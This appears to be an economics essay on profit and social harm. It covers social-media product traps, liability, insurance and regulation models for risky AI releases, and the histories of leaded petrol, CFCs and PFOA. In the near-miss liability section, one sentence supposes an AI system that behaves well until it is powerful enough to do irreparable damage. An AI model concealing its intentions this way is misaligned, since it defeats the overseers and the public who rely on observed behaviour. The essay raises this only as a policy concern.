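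Results varied across the 45 designs by more than chance can explain. The spread in their true effects was about 1.6 times the typical experiment's standard error, the usual measure of chance error in a result. A reader who saw only one of the experiments could easily have been misled, and the same caution applies to the Swiss and Chinese markets. The participants also made quick decisions for small sums. A manager whose factory will close unless it cuts costs faces much stronger pressure, and if competition does drive out conscientious firms over time, as Alchian's argument implies, an experiment lasting a few minutes would not detect it.

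### Customers who suffer and stay

So far customers have been well protected, because they notice when a product hurts them and stop buying it. A business that buys an AI system to write its invoices will notice if the totals are wrong. But customers can be worse off because a product exists and still have good reason to keep using it.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes a product market trap, in which active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist, but each uses it because the others do. The paper's example is social media. A student who leaves Instagram while every friend stays on it misses invitations and jokes, and may be lonelier than if nobody had ever joined. The pressure to join grows with the number of users, so a platform can begin with people who enjoy it and later draw in people who do not.

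They tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students and used the navigation app Maps for comparison. The students first named the payment they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then named the payment they would need if other participants at their university were also asked to switch it off, and some presumably did. Finally, they said what they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants at their university, themselves included, to switch it off together. The researchers told them that some offers would be real, at a randomly chosen price, and would depend on their earlier answers, so exaggerating could cost a student money.

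Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief based on the experiment, report these averages:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
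| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

For the average TikTok user, staying on the platform is worth $55 more than being the only one to leave, but having everybody leave is worth $24 more than staying. Being the only one off the platform is therefore $79 worse than having no platform at all, and that difference keeps the user there. A company that looks only at its own accounts sees a customer who would have to be paid $55 to give up its product for a month, and concludes that the product is very valuable.

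The same trap distorts estimates of social value. An economist would normally measure consumer surplus by asking how much each user would have to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. For TikTok, that gives $55. Measured against a campus where nobody has the app, the figure is minus $24. The usual measure gets the sign wrong because it takes everyone else's use as given, so a platform can appear to benefit its users while making them worse off on average.

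Non-users wanted the platforms gone even more than users did. Among participants who did not use the platform in question, 83 percent would have paid something to switch off TikTok for everyone, and 56 percent would have paid to switch off Instagram. This external harm to non-users is profitable for the company because it pushes them to join. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a platform can raise demand by making life without it worse, and note that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without an account.

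Two measures of how much users want to be rid of TikTok and Instagram rank the platforms in opposite order. TikTok users would pay a fair amount on average for a collective exit, and 60 percent of them put a negative value on the platform's existence. Instagram users would pay only $6 on average, and 46 percent gave a negative value. But 57 percent of Instagram users said they would rather live in a world without the platform, compared with 33 percent of TikTok users and 5 percent of Maps users. A student might pay for a month in which the whole campus is off TikTok and still want it back afterwards. That would explain why TikTok looks worse by payments than by opinions, but not why Instagram shows the reverse.

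The participants were all college students, who probably care more than most adults about what their friends are doing. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out, the most common reason. But a third of the TikTok users in this group cited addiction, which calls for different remedies, and almost as many cited entertainment. The experiment also covered four weeks on single campuses. Someone with relatives abroad or a business to advertise might need to be paid far more than $47 to leave.

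Ordinary competition offers these users little help. The first people to switch to a more pleasant app will find few others there, and if the app grows large enough to be worth joining, it may put the same pressure on everyone who hasn't joined. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that breaking up the large platforms would by itself free users from this pressure. Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, which works with retailers and other firms to get groups of people off social media for a while at the same time. This gives them a financial interest in the problem they describe, but it is also a fair test of whether a market can sell people a way to get off social media. They say it is an open question whether many people will buy it.

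## Liability and insurance: how much a firm must pay for its profits to be a good guide

The fishermen downstream of a polluting factory cannot boycott it, but they can sue. Liability, which is what a firm must legally pay for harm it has caused, gives the firm a reason to care about them. If courts charged the right amount, a technology that did more harm than good would lose money, and firms would abandon it without a ban. The right amount equals all the harm only if the firm also collects all the benefit.

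### The right amount

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out the amount for a firm deciding whether to release an AI system, though they note that the same reasoning fits products such as driverless cars. If the technology is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and its customers gain *C* beyond the price they pay. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster that costs society *D* in total, of which the firm pays *L*. Let *λ* be the chance that it is unsafe. The firm's expected profit from a release is

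(1 − *λ*) − *λL*,

which is positive if *λ* is below 1/(1 + *L*). The expected value to society is

(1 − *λ*)(1 + *C*) − *λD*,

which is positive if *λ* is below (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C* + *D*). The two thresholds coincide when *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*). If the firm collects half of the benefit, it makes the right decision when it also pays for half of the harm.

| Customers' gain *C* | Harm *D* | Liability *L* | Firm releases if the risk is below | Release is worthwhile for society if the risk is below |
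|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Suppose *C* is 1, *D* is 100 and *L* is 3, and engineers put the risk at 10 percent. The firm expects to make 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and goes ahead, while society expects to lose 8.2. If the firm's liability were raised to 50, it would go ahead exactly when society expects to gain. With liability for the full 100, it would also abandon worthwhile technologies with a risk between 1 and 2 percent.

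The same mistake is much larger when customers gain a lot and the possible harm is modest. If *C* is 4 and the firm pays for all of a harm of 3, it gives up whenever the risk exceeds 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the firm would expect to lose 0.6, while society would expect to gain 1.8.

Taken literally, the formula can justify very low payments. William Nordhaus's estimate of the small share of an innovation's value that innovators capture would put *C* at about 44, so the firm should pay about a forty-fifth of the harm it causes. Few victims would accept that. The formula also treats the risk as fixed, when firms can usually reduce it. With *C* at 1, *D* at 100 and *L* at 50, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1.02 to society but only 0.51 to the firm. If the precaution needed to do so costs 0.8, it is worth taking for society, but the firm would skip it. A liability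 low enough to get the release decision right therefore gives the firm too little incentive to take precautions.

Pigou's two remedies together avoid this problem. If the firm paid for all the harm and received a subsidy equal to the external benefit, its profit would match the value to society, and it would choose the right releases and the right precautions. In practice, nobody knows *C* very accurately, and patents and research grants already provide some of the subsidy.

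Choi and colleagues also add a second period, in which the firm can withdraw a product that has proved unsafe. In the first period, the firm can either release the product or run a private test that catches some unsafe products and passes every safe one. Suppose again that *C* = 1, *D* = 100 and *L* = 3, that the two periods count equally, and that the test catches 80 percent of unsafe products. The firm then releases the product immediately if the risk is below about 29 percent, tests it first if the risk is between 29 and 62.5 percent, and abandons it if the risk is higher. The socially best limits are about 2.4 and 9.1 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, the firm skips the test, although the product would be too dangerous to release even if it passed. Setting *L* at *D*/(1 + *C*) again makes the firm's limits match the socially best ones, though Choi and colleagues find that they can differ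 again when the firm has a rival.

### Useful work that liability stops

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case in which liability was probably too high. American makers of medical implants bought their polymers from large chemical companies, for which implants were a tiny market. Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon failed in many patients. The small company that made them went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Other suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that patenting in implants then fell substantially compared with other medical devices, while patenting in polymers showed no significant change.

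The formula helps explain the pattern. A supplier made very little money from the polymer in an implant, while a patient might regain the use of a joint, so *C* was far larger than the supplier's profit. Even a small chance of a lawsuit outweighed the profit from the sale. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits. Patents don't measure patients' losses perfectly, since some of the implants that were never developed might have failed as the jaw implants did. But patenting fell for implants in general, although the suits were a response to a few bad ones.

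### Why firms usually pay less than the harm

The patients turned to DuPont because the implant maker was judgment-proof, meaning that its assets were too small to pay for the harm. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, analysed this problem in the 1980s. A firm with assets of 3 will pay only 3, even if a court awards damages of 100. A disaster that costs 100 is therefore no worse for the firm than one that costs 3, and the firm takes only as much care as the smaller loss would justify. A large company can also limit its losses by putting its most hazardous work in a small subsidiary, because shareholders, including parent companies, usually lose no more than they invested.

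A limit on what firms can pay may even lead them to choose designs that risk the worst accidents. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets can choose between two designs. The first has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm, and the second has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion. Expected harm is $5 million for the first and $50 million for the second. But because bankruptcy limits the firm's loss to $100 million, it expects to pay $5 million in damages for the first design and only $1 million for the second. If the designs are otherwise equal, the firm chooses the second, even though its expected harm is ten times as great. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the hope of a government bailout has a similar effect, since it also limits what a firm expects to lose.

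Even a rich firm pays only if somebody connects the harm to it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that harm from AI may be hard to measure and to trace to a particular model or developer. The same is true of a cancer that a chemical causes in one out of a thousand people exposed to it. Lawsuits also take time, and some harms take decades to appear. Suppose a firm does $100 million of damage today, has a 30 percent chance of ever having to pay, and would pay in 30 years. If its investors want a return of 8 percent a year, the expected payment is worth about $3 million to them now. This is the first case in the table, where *D* is 100 and *L* is 3, in millions of dollars. Even a solvent firm facing honest courts would then release a product with a one-in-five chance of being unsafe.

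Courts can correct for low odds of detection by raising the damages. If only three offenders in ten are held liable, each of those three should pay about 3.3 times the harm it caused. This requires courts to estimate how many offenders escape, and the higher damages make it more likely that those held liable cannot pay.

Multiplying damages does not deter a firm from causing a harm that would leave nobody to sue. A pandemic or an AI system that killed most of humanity would presumably also stop the courts from working. The firm's owners would have their own reasons to avoid such a disaster, but the threat of damages would not add to them.

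### Damages for near misses

One response is to charge firms for the smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this for AI in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that people lose control of it. Hanson would make the owners of AI systems pay for near misses, and pay more the closer the miss, on the theory that precautions against near misses would also protect against the worst case. The liability would be strict, so a firm would owe damages however careful it had been, whereas drivers generally owe damages for car accidents only if they were negligent. The law already applies strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers, because courts have difficulty judging how much care is enough with unfamiliar dangers.

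Law professor Gabriel Weil has a similar plan. The AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes it as changing tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, so that people could sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Awards would include punitive damages, a sum on top of the victims' losses, to account for the catastrophe that nobody could sue over.

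That extra sum depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, an expected harm of $1 billion. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss, an extra $10 billion in damages for the near miss gives the firm an expected cost of $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 100, the extra sum must be $100 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. The plan therefore reduces the problem of judgment-proof firms most when near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

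Charging firms for small accidents also helps prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. A company that lets an AI system send unsupervised email risks a fraud today and might risk something far worse with a more capable system, so making it pay for the fraud would discourage the larger risk too. But if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do irreparable damage, there will be no near miss to charge for. Charging for near misses would also give firms more reason to conceal them, especially the closest ones. And a jury would have to put a dollar value on the risk of a catastrophe that had not happened, when experts' estimates of the odds differ by factors of a hundred or more.

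However, the amount a firm must pay does not have to be very accurate to be useful. A firm that expects to pay a tenth of the right amount has more reason to be careful than one that expects to pay nothing. No one has to specify the correct precautions in advance, either. The firm chooses them, and it usually knows its own technology better than a legislator does.

### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance, because most of the cover would compensate other people for losses that the firm would never pay for itself. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. Without insurance, it expects to lose $100,000 a year. Full cover would cost at least $10 million a year, so the firm will not buy it unless the law requires it.

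If the law does require insurance, the firm pays for the expected harm in advance through its premium, and the work continues only if it earns enough to cover that premium. Insurers can also reward precautions by charging less. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would save society $5 million a year, but it would save an uninsured firm only $50,000. An insurer that can verify the safeguard works could lower the premium by up to $5 million a year, and the firm will install the safeguard if the discount exceeds $2 million.

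LawAI, a research institute on AI and the law, argues in a blog post that insurers help customers prevent accidents out of self-interest. Cheaper premiums attract customers, and once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money whenever an accident is avoided. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. But insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can limit it by making the customer pay part of the loss, inspecting the customer's work, or refusing to pay after gross negligence.

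Insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard in some industries but not in others. Trout reports that some insurers have enforced safety codes, funded research into safer methods and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risk to win market share, or have encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance can add least for small risks and product accidents, where buyers already punish careless firms. It has the most potential for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers do little to discipline firms over these and managers tend to be overconfident about rare events.

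Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few major developers would have to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they owned together. Sharing one insurer would give each developer a stake in the others' safety and remove the temptation to undercut competitors on price. Trout would forbid a developer from insuring with a company that it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the firm. Trout thinks a broad requirement to insure against everyday risks would be worse. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the article.

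The market is not moving towards such an arrangement by itself, as policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that Trout's mandate would cover. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies altogether, and attribute this to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. An insurer may decline to quote a price because it thinks a technology is dangerous or because it can't judge the danger. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the technology for reasons that might have little to do with how dangerous it is.

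Insurers can be judgment-proof too, which is one reason policies have a maximum payout. Harm above that maximum does not affect the premium. The problem is worst with human extinction, which an insurer could charge very little to cover because no one would be left to make a claim.

A company that could owe damages only after the event would treat a risk of killing everyone as free. To deal with this, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would pay in advance the people whose lives it put at risk. Suppose a project had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, and each of 8 billion people would accept $20 to bear that risk. The developer would owe $160 billion before it started.

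This is closer to a tax than to insurance, since nobody gets any money when the disaster happens, and someone has to decide what the risk is. If an official puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the developer puts it at 1 in 10 million, the bills they calculate differ by a factor of 10,000, and there is no record of past extinctions to settle the disagreement. Some people would refuse any price. The scheme can also lead to the mistake in the fourth row of the table. A technology with a small chance of catastrophe and a large chance of curing most diseases might be worth the risk to nearly everyone, yet its developer would pay for all of the danger and collect only part of the benefit. Soares's underlying argument still holds, since a person who risks other people's lives without being able to compensate them is taking something from them, but it does not establish what the price should be.

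### Paying afterwards or getting permission first

These proposals all leave the decision to the firm and change what it pays. A regulator could instead ban a technology or require approval before its release. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) compares four policies in a model where scientists can improve either of two rival technologies and firms choose which one to use. Either technology may be harmful, and people find out only by using it.

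Suppose the technology in use is worth $10 million a year to a firm and does $15 million of harm to others, and an improved version would be worth $20 million and do the same harm. A ban on research is the worst of the four policies, because the firm keeps using the harmful version and never gets the better one. A ban on use ends the harm but also ends the research, because nobody could sell the result. A tax of $15 million a year stops the firm from using the current version and leaves scientists a reason to develop the improved one, whose value would exceed its harm by $5 million a year. Gans calls this doubling down on a harmful technology, and it can be the best policy.

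Liability does at least as well as the tax because it also covers harm that nobody has yet proven. Suppose the firm can now choose between the improved version, worth $5 million to both the firm and society, and an untested technology worth $9 million to the firm, with a one-in-three chance of doing $15 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the untested technology is worth $4 million to society. If the tax applies only to proven harm, the firm picks the untested technology because it is still worth $9 million to the firm. Making the firm liable for whatever harm occurs reduces that to an expected $4 million, so the firm picks the improved version, which is also better for society.

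That result weakens if firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause. If the firm could pay at most the $9 million it earned from the untested technology, its expected payment for harm would be $3 million. It would then compare $5 million with $6 million and make the wrong choice again. Gans builds such a limit into the model, and liability still does at least as well as the tax on average. But the model assumes that courts can hold both the maker and the user of a technology liable, and Gans acknowledges that real tort law may reach only one of them. Gans also finds that the case for a ban grows stronger if the harm exceeds even the improved version's value. The model is therefore better evidence about a polluting industrial process than about a technology that might kill millions of people.

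Guerreiro and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about liability, mainly because the developers in their model are more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose society puts the chance of a $1 billion harm at 10 percent, the developer puts it at 1 percent, and the product would earn $50 million. Society expects $100 million in harm and would be better off without the product. The developer, facing full liability, expects to pay $10 million and releases it. Multiplying the damages by ten would stop this developer, but it would also stop developers with realistic estimates from releasing products that are worth having.

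Charging the developer $100 million in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, would prevent that release whatever the developer believed. A tax on expected harm fails earlier, when the developer decides how many people should try the product in a limited test. A larger test is more likely to reveal the risks, but it exposes more people to them. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and a profitable release to follow, so it wants a larger test than a pessimistic one. In one version of the model, a developer that thinks testing is twice as valuable relative to its cost enrols four times as many people. The regulator would have to set a different tax for each developer according to its beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimists because pessimists pay less. A single tax rate can make the average test the right size, but some tests will still be too large and others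 too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of users directly and decide on full release after seeing the results. The regulator need not know what each developer believes, because the same limit applies to every developer. Unlike liability, the policy also works when a developer cannot pay damages greater than its revenue. Their example of a restricted release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about potential risks, although no regulator had required it.

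Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome in their model by the regulator's beliefs, so the model cannot show what happens if the regulator is wrong. A regulator who overestimates a risk will refuse good products, and the people who would have bought them may never know. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the danger. They also warn that large firms may shape the rules in their own favour. In Gans's model, by contrast, everyone starts with the same beliefs about the harm, which removes the main reason to prefer permission in advance.

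The two models also differ from the benchmark in what the firm earns. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a monopolist charges each household the most it will pay, so buyers gain nothing beyond what they pay and *C* is zero. Making the firm pay for all the harm is then correct if beliefs agree. With competition or ordinary pricing, *C* is positive, and a regulator who taxed the whole harm without rewarding the benefit to buyers would again stop some useful work.

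### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A regulator can also allow a technology in some industries before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's but which may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back to the old technology. In their example, schools may be unable to give up AI chatbots even after learning that they harm students. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, so it makes sense to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others gradually.

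Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, which reprints the paper, gives the numbers behind the paper's illustration. It assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year. The hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster that has not happened yet, therefore starts at 1 percent. Each industry has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what the new technology produces there. The two technologies start out equally productive, the old one improves by 2 percent a year, and future output is discounted at 4 percent a year.

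If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year and no disaster occurs, the formula implies that no industry should adopt it for about 13 years. About 11 percent of industries should be using it after 20 years, 40 percent after 30, and all of them after about 41. By year 30 the hazard rate has fallen to about a quarter of 1 percent.

In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly once adoption is under way. If it improves by 3.5 percent a year, the first industries should adopt it about three years sooner, but only 30 percent of industries should be using it after 30 years, and the last should wait until about year 46. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, and partly because rapid growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years of delay sacrifice relatively little.

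These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. Adoption starts late partly because the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so users gain little by switching early. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, so it can learn simply by waiting. Gans assumes that people learn only from use, in which case they learn nothing during a long delay. Which assumption is more accurate presumably depends on the danger. Researchers can discover in a laboratory that an AI model helps people write malicious software, but they can hardly discover there how it affects an election.

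The two papers also differ on whether improving a harmful technology can make it beneficial overall. In Gans's main model, the harm stays fixed as the technology improves, so the benefits can eventually exceed it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, the harm grows in proportion to the benefits, so a technology that does more harm than good will still do so when it is twice as powerful. Their assumption seems more realistic for a tool that criminals can use, and Gans's for a factory whose waste stays the same as its product improves.

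In either case, firms that pay for only part of the damage adopt too fast. In Lensman's illustration, a firm that paid for none of it would switch almost immediately instead of waiting 13 years or more. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because the industries with the most to lose from a disaster are not always those that do the most damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would adopt early when they should be among the last. A different tax for each industry could correct both the speed and the order. If the government can't set taxes that precisely, Acemoglu and Lensman recommend prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk of a disaster is low enough.

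## Leaded petrol, CFCs and PFOA: what ended three profitable harms

The American chemical company DuPont made tetraethyl lead for petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans, and Teflon, which it produced using a chemical called PFOA. Each business made money for decades while harming people far beyond its customers, and each has since ended, at least in its original form. Their histories show how much of the change came from profit and loss and how much from governments and courts.

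### Leaded petrol

Early car engines knocked, meaning that part of the fuel exploded too soon, which wasted power and could damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. GM's researchers knew that ethanol worked too, but a gallon of fuel needed far more of it, and no company could control its supply. GM could patent the use of lead, and in 1924 it and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

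Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and the first victims were workers handling it in concentrated form. In October 1924 five men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales the following May. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust might poison the public too slowly for anyone to notice. A government committee spent about seven months examining drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research, which scientists paid by the industry carried out for most of the next four decades.

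Sales resumed, and by the late 1930s about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962 for about $200 million.

The phase-out of leaded petrol began with limits on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut several exhaust gases by about 90 percent. They met the standards with catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. To protect health, the EPA also began to limit lead in the remaining petrol. Ethyl challenged those limits in court and lost in 1976. By January 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams a gallon, down from 1.1 grams a year earlier, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996.

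The law created the demand for unleaded petrol. Once cars needed it, refiners found ways to supply it, and leaded sales shrank as people scrapped their old cars. But leaded was a few cents cheaper, and in the early 1980s more than a tenth of drivers whose cars required unleaded filled up with leaded anyway.

Government surveys found that the average American's blood lead fell 78 percent, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 by about 1990. Among children aged one to five, it fell from 15 to 3.6. Food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder over the same years, so the phase-out of leaded petrol does not explain the whole decline, but between 1976 and 1980 blood lead fell closely in step with the amount of lead that refiners used.

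The lead additive stayed profitable abroad. In 2010 Innospec, by then its last major maker, pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people if they leaked. CFCs did not burn and were barely toxic, so for more than forty years they looked like an improvement for everyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

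DuPont, the largest maker, told Congress that year that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence fell short.

Sales of spray cans dropped in the mid-1970s, before the United States banned most CFC propellants in 1978. The household-products company S.C. Johnson gave them up in 1975. Switching to a pump spray did almost nothing to protect the buyer from ozone loss, so the drop in sales is good evidence that customers sometimes act to protect strangers. But switching cost them very little, because other propellants were cheaper than CFCs.

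CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, concluded that they would cost several times as much, and largely stopped its search in about 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. If a pound of CFC costs $1, a pound of the substitute costs $3, and a refrigerator holds half a pound, switching adds $1 to the cost of the refrigerator, which its buyer would hardly notice. But the manufacturer must also redesign the compressor, with no benefit that its customers can see, so DuPont had no buyers for the substitute without a rule requiring the switch.

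British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

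The new science probably explains why DuPont acted in March 1988, and the treaty explains why it could afford to, since its rivals faced the same cap on production and its customers would soon need something else. A more cynical explanation is that DuPont expected to make more money from the substitutes. The treaty certainly made that more likely, because a cap makes CFCs scarce and raises their price towards that of the alternative, and a company with large laboratories can expect to beat smaller rivals to the new market. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only some 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and half of that business was already due to end by law. But the company had no full range of substitutes ready and had resisted deep cuts until three weeks before the announcement, so it doesn't seem to have been following a plan. Governments later brought the deadline for industrial countries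 forward to 1996. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

### PFOA and the meeting of May 1984

Heckert was also on DuPont's board in 1984, when the company found PFOA in its neighbours' drinking water. DuPont had used the chemical since 1951 at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, to keep Teflon from clumping during production. Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct what followed in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, using internal documents that came out in lawsuits. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the Ohio River, the air and landfills.

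DuPont's researchers found in the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical did not break down and that it built up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont then checked seven babies born to women who worked with PFOA, found that two had birth defects, and moved women out of the unit. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public places, and some samples contained PFOA.

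DuPont had limits for exposure to PFOA (which it called C-8) inside the plant, but a chart attached to Schmid (1984), *C-8 Meeting Summary*, lists the public exposure limits as "none established". The summary describes a meeting at headquarters on 22 May 1984, where managers considered what to do. According to Shapira and Zingales, they could stop using PFOA, keep using it and destroy some of the emissions, or keep using it and do nothing. DuPont went on to more than double production and did not build the incinerator that its engineers had priced.

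### Whether it paid to pollute

Shapira and Zingales convert every cost and benefit into its value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours | $369 million |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| DuPont's later legal payments | About $100 million |

The profit estimate is based on $100 million to $200 million a year being at stake until 2013. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about 15 cents per pound of product. The harm estimate covers six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA, including kidney and testicular cancer, with each life lost valued at $3.6 million.

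On these numbers, making Teflon with PFOA was worth more than the harm it did, so the technology as a whole was not socially harmful. Releasing the chemical was the mistake, because the incinerator would have prevented up to $369 million of harm for less than $19 million if it had worked.

A company that cares only about its shareholders makes a different comparison. It should build the incinerator if

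*q*(*L* + *R*) > *A*,

where *q* is the chance that it will have to pay, *L* is what it would pay, *R* is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation, and *A* is the cost of the incinerator. With *R* set at zero, the incinerator is worthwhile for shareholders only if *q* is above 19 percent. A manager who put the chance at 10 percent would expect to pay $10 million and would save about $9 million by doing nothing.

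The payments look small because they came late. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. Applying that rate to their list gives these values:

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | $0.06 million |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
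| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | EPA settlement | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | About 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

The total supports their figure of $100 million. But they also write that $1 billion paid in 2017 is equivalent to $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, it is only $46 million. About two thirds of DuPont's cost came from what it agreed to pay in 2005, so a delay of 21 years was enough to make most of the payments cheap.

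### Testing the assumptions

The 19 percent threshold varies moderately with the assumptions. An appendix to the article gives the ten-year interest rate in May 1984 as 13.5 percent, which suits a decision with consequences over decades better than a short-term rate does. Discounting everything at that rate reduces the payments to about $43 million and the incinerator's cost to about $12 million, which raises the threshold to 27 percent. The original cost of $18.8 million seems to be based on DuPont running the incinerator forever. If it ran only until 2013, the cost would be about $15 million and the threshold 16 percent.

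The incinerator would also have dealt with only part of the problem, since Schmid's charts show it treating exhaust from the dryers. The plant was releasing about 16,000 pounds of PFOA a year into the air and a similar amount into water. DuPont planned to reduce the discharges to water by switching one process to another chemical. In *C-8 Environmental Status*, Raines (1983) had expected the switch by mid-1984. Managers at the May meeting also noted that the company was already liable for 32 years of past emissions, which no new equipment could undo. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the later payments, *q* would have had to exceed 38 percent to justify it. This correction strengthens the argument that polluting was profitable. It barely affects the social case for the incinerator, which had to prevent only about 5 percent of the estimated harm to be worth its cost.

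That harm may be overstated, although Shapira and Zingales call their estimate ultraconservative. They assume 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year, or more than 3,900 by 2012, but they report that only about 3,500 of the 70,000 residents had been diagnosed with any of the six diseases by then. Some of the sick may have died, moved away or never come forward. The estimate also excludes some harms, namely damage to the environment, to anyone living further away and the suffering of people who survived. If the true harm were a tenth of their figure and the incinerator prevented half of it, the benefit would still roughly equal the cost, so the estimate would have to be badly wrong before doing nothing became the better choice for society.

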